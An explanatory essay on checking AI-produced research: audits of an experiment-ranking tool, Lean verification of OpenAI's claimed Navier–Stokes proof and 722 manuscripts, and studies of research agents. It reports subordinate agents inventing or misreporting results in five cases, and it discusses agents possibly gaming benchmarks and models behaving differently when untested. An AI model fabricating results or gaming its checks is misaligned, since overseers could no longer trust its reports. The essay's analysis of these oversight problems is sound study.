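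One of the paper's invented examples concerns a tool that ranks AI training experiments and automatically passes on the best one. People have reviewed every pull request for the tool. The team's leader describes the design well and says that the tool ignores experiments that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing results with the median of the others, so an unfinished experiment could rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

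In another example, an engineer can't explain why a test result changed by six points between two runs, and his reason for ignoring the first run is unsound. He still passes the audit because he knows what he did, which causes were plausible and what he left unresolved. The audit therefore measures whether people understand their work. A team that does may still have done the work badly, so a good result would not replace tests or review.

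The number of audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If a fraction f of the company's work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25 percent, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding one. If f is 5 percent, 17 audits have only a 58 percent chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99 percent. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would have about a 90 percent chance of finding one when f is 25 percent.

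The paper suggests a first trial of 22 audits over three months. It estimates that the trial would take two auditors a total of about 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150 hours, excluding the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. That comes to about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. This workload seems small for a leading AI company, but the auditors would need to be as expert as the people they question, and such people are scarce.

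Nobody has yet run such a trial, and the paper describes its grading rules as immature. One proposed measure of success is that two auditors grading separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. Agreement would show that the grades are consistent, but not that teams with better grades produce fewer faults. If the trial found no gaps in understanding, that could mean the staff understood their work well or the audit was bad at finding gaps. A company could learn more by following the audited work for a year and comparing the grades with the faults that turned up.

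The proposal also assumes that people can still understand the work if they take the time. The paper argues that reviewers will probably have too much AI output to read long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. If so, audits address the more urgent problem, because they give staff a reason to read what they approve. If agents start to produce work that no expert can follow, even diligent staff would fail the audits, and the company would have to stop using the work or drop the requirement.

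## Case reports from mathematics and scientific research

AI agents have already produced mathematics that experts struggle to follow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit, and the agents concluded that they do. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans".

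Nobody could have followed the agents' process either. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the language of the proof assistant Lean so that a computer could check it.

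### What a proof assistant checks

A proof written for Lean has to include every step, even those that a proof written for people would leave for a trained reader to fill in. Each step applies a rule to earlier statements. For example, one step might go from "the square of every odd number is odd" and "7 is odd" to "the square of 7 is odd". A small program called the kernel checks that the rules allow each step, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

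As with other certificates, a mathematician can check that a Lean proof is valid without trusting its author or following its reasoning. She has to trust only a few basic axioms and the proof assistant's kernel, a program of a few thousand lines. Programmers have occasionally found bugs in such kernels, but Lean also has independently written checkers, and a false proof would have to get past those as well.

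She also has to trust the formal statement of the theorem, because a certificate only shows that an answer meets the stated condition. The Navier–Stokes equations include a term for viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. Without it they become the Euler equations, a separate problem. Suppose the formal statement were that a flow can break down when the viscosity is zero or more, instead of more than zero. The kernel would then accept a proof about the Euler equations, even though the original problem would remain unsolved.

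A theorem can also be vacuously true. If it is about all flows with two particular properties, and no flow has both, the kernel will accept a proof that shows nothing about any real flow.

A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people have much less to read when software checks the proof. In the public Lean benchmark for AI systems, people review each new problem before it is added, and software verifies the solutions. Most of the problems need only definitions from Lean's shared library and perhaps a page of additional set-up. In fields the library doesn't cover, someone has to write the definitions first, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

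The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported in October that the institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed analysis and verification. The institute's rules require a deliberately long review.

### The 722 manuscripts

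On 6 October, OpenAI published many more results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

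OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

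OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

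Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found the error, it worked but came too late. Discovery by outsiders would have depended on the right people choosing to read that manuscript.

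The November report still listed three withdrawals and Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results. Nobody appears to have reviewed the whole collection by then. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group said its involvement did not validate them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

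Other readers couldn't follow the work well enough to judge it. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand a manuscript about a problem he had long found interesting. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Lee asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the more prominent results, and the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That answer alone doesn't show that the proof is wrong, so she would still need an expert or a Lean proof to find out.

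Reviewing the results without Lean is especially risky because the model attempted so many problems. If it offered proofs for all 4,000 and 300 were right, even a reviewer who accepted every correct proof and only 2 percent of the wrong ones would approve 300 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones. About one in five approved proofs would be wrong. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

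### What Lean leaves to mathematicians

A proof can be valid without containing anything new. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results with Lean proofs. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness and claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts who studied the proofs found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean's kernel can't detect this because it has no record of who thought of an idea first.

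An earlier mistake shows how much a claim of novelty can depend on one specialist. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

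Mathematicians also have to decide whether a result matters. Buzzard considered only seven of his 30 manuscripts relevant, and just one of them had a Lean proof. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. An agent that chooses its own questions could choose easy ones of little interest, so the number it answers is a poor measure of how useful it is.

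People often want to learn more from a proof than whether a result is true. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations would probably provide new tools for studying fluids, which could lead to better models of turbulence. The Lean proof can settle whether a flow can break down, but it may not provide those tools.

### Two research papers and their expert judges

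Most research has no equivalent of the kernel. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the tables of data given to a model start to differ in character from those it was built to handle. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

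The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and web access. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but the agents did all the engineering for the research itself.

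The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Detecting changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The main faults were in the reasoning and the choice of data. The agent working on changed data tried a few possible warning signs, found that none worked and concluded that no useful sign existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" and found that the paper largely repeated earlier work. The personas agent studied traits that appeared hand-picked and used a measure that may have been circular. David Africa, one of the authors who reviewed that paper, said that heavy hedging often hid what the agent had done.

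Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to trace how the papers went wrong. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

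These were mostly honest errors. The researchers found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence didn't support them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the lead agent caught this before the final draft.

### How much expertise the judges needed

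The graders had spent months on the same questions. The researchers studied only two papers because, they say, this kind of review takes days. An agent's ordinary client would know much less about the subject. She might notice that both papers exceeded the page limit, but she would need to know the literature to see that one of them largely repeated earlier work. The graders were better at the task than the agent, so the study can't show how many of the faults a less able client would have missed.

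Even experts can disagree about research papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Conference reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper and may not specialise in its subject.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. An agent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected firmly, and it listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewer can recognise good research or rejects everything.

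The human verdicts also call for caution. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. But when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The agents also had much less time than the original authors, but they left part of their budgets unspent, which suggests that more time alone might not have helped.

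### Research with a score

Automated research looks far more successful when researchers can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in other AI models. The ten kinds of behaviour included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, and the results were scored on public benchmarks.

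Anthropic, whose Claude model did the research, reports improvements on all ten without a loss of general ability. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise it to 94 and the human researchers' method to 68. Anthropic attributes the agents' result to repeated testing, so the comparison may partly reflect how many attempts each side could make.

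The agents might have found ways to score well on the benchmarks without making the models safer, so the researchers tested the best methods on other benchmarks withheld from the agents. The methods still worked. They also worked in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. These results make it much less likely that the agents merely exploited quirks of particular tests.

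But the benchmarks would miss an unwanted behaviour that nobody has learned to measure, or one that a model shows only when it can tell that nobody is testing it. Petri can explore more varied situations, but it uses AI models to conduct and score the conversations, so it could miss a fault that those models don't recognise. The scores also don't measure whether a method helps anyone understand why the behaviour occurs, which a conference reviewer would probably want to know.

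The agents in the two studies worked on different problems, so the results can't show how much the scoring itself contributed. It plausibly helped, though, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could try a method, see its score and try again. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, and often decided badly. Much of the human judgment in the scored study had gone into the benchmarks before the agents started work.

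### Errors that nobody reports

A single case can establish that something is possible. The Navier–Stokes proof, if its formal statement is right, shows that agents can solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians and give people a practical way to check the answer. The two rejected papers show that an agent can do competent engineering and still draw a conclusion that its experiments don't support, and their logs show how this happened.

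Cases like these can't show how often agents' work is wrong because, as with reverted code, people report only the errors they notice. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because most of the manuscripts without a Lean proof may not have had a careful reader.

Published successes are also a selected group. When OpenAI published its ten results in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without solving. In October it disclosed how many it had attempted, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved ones too. If each of the 372 families solved one problem and all the proofs are right, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of the 4,000. Anyone who saw only the published results would think the model much more reliable than that.

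Kirgis and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI-written papers that pass peer review. Suppose a reviewer accepts one bad paper in ten. A developer who submits 20 bad papers has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, and may announce only that one.

Choosing the tasks in advance and publishing every attempt prevents developers from reporting only their successes. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, outside mathematicians set ten research problems, and OpenAI published attempts at all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct after hearing from experts, who also found an error in one it had been confident about. Ten problems are too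 few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the published attempts include the failures.

OpenAI could get a useful estimate of the error rate among its October manuscripts without Lean proofs by having experts check 100 of them, chosen at random. If five were wrong, the error rate among the rest would probably be between about 2 and 11 percent, assuming that the experts missed nothing. Lean could do some of the checking, although a proof could be correct even if an attempt to translate it failed. For papers like the two that Kirgis and colleagues studied, an expert would have to do every check. At three days per paper, a sample of 100 would take 300 days of experts' time.
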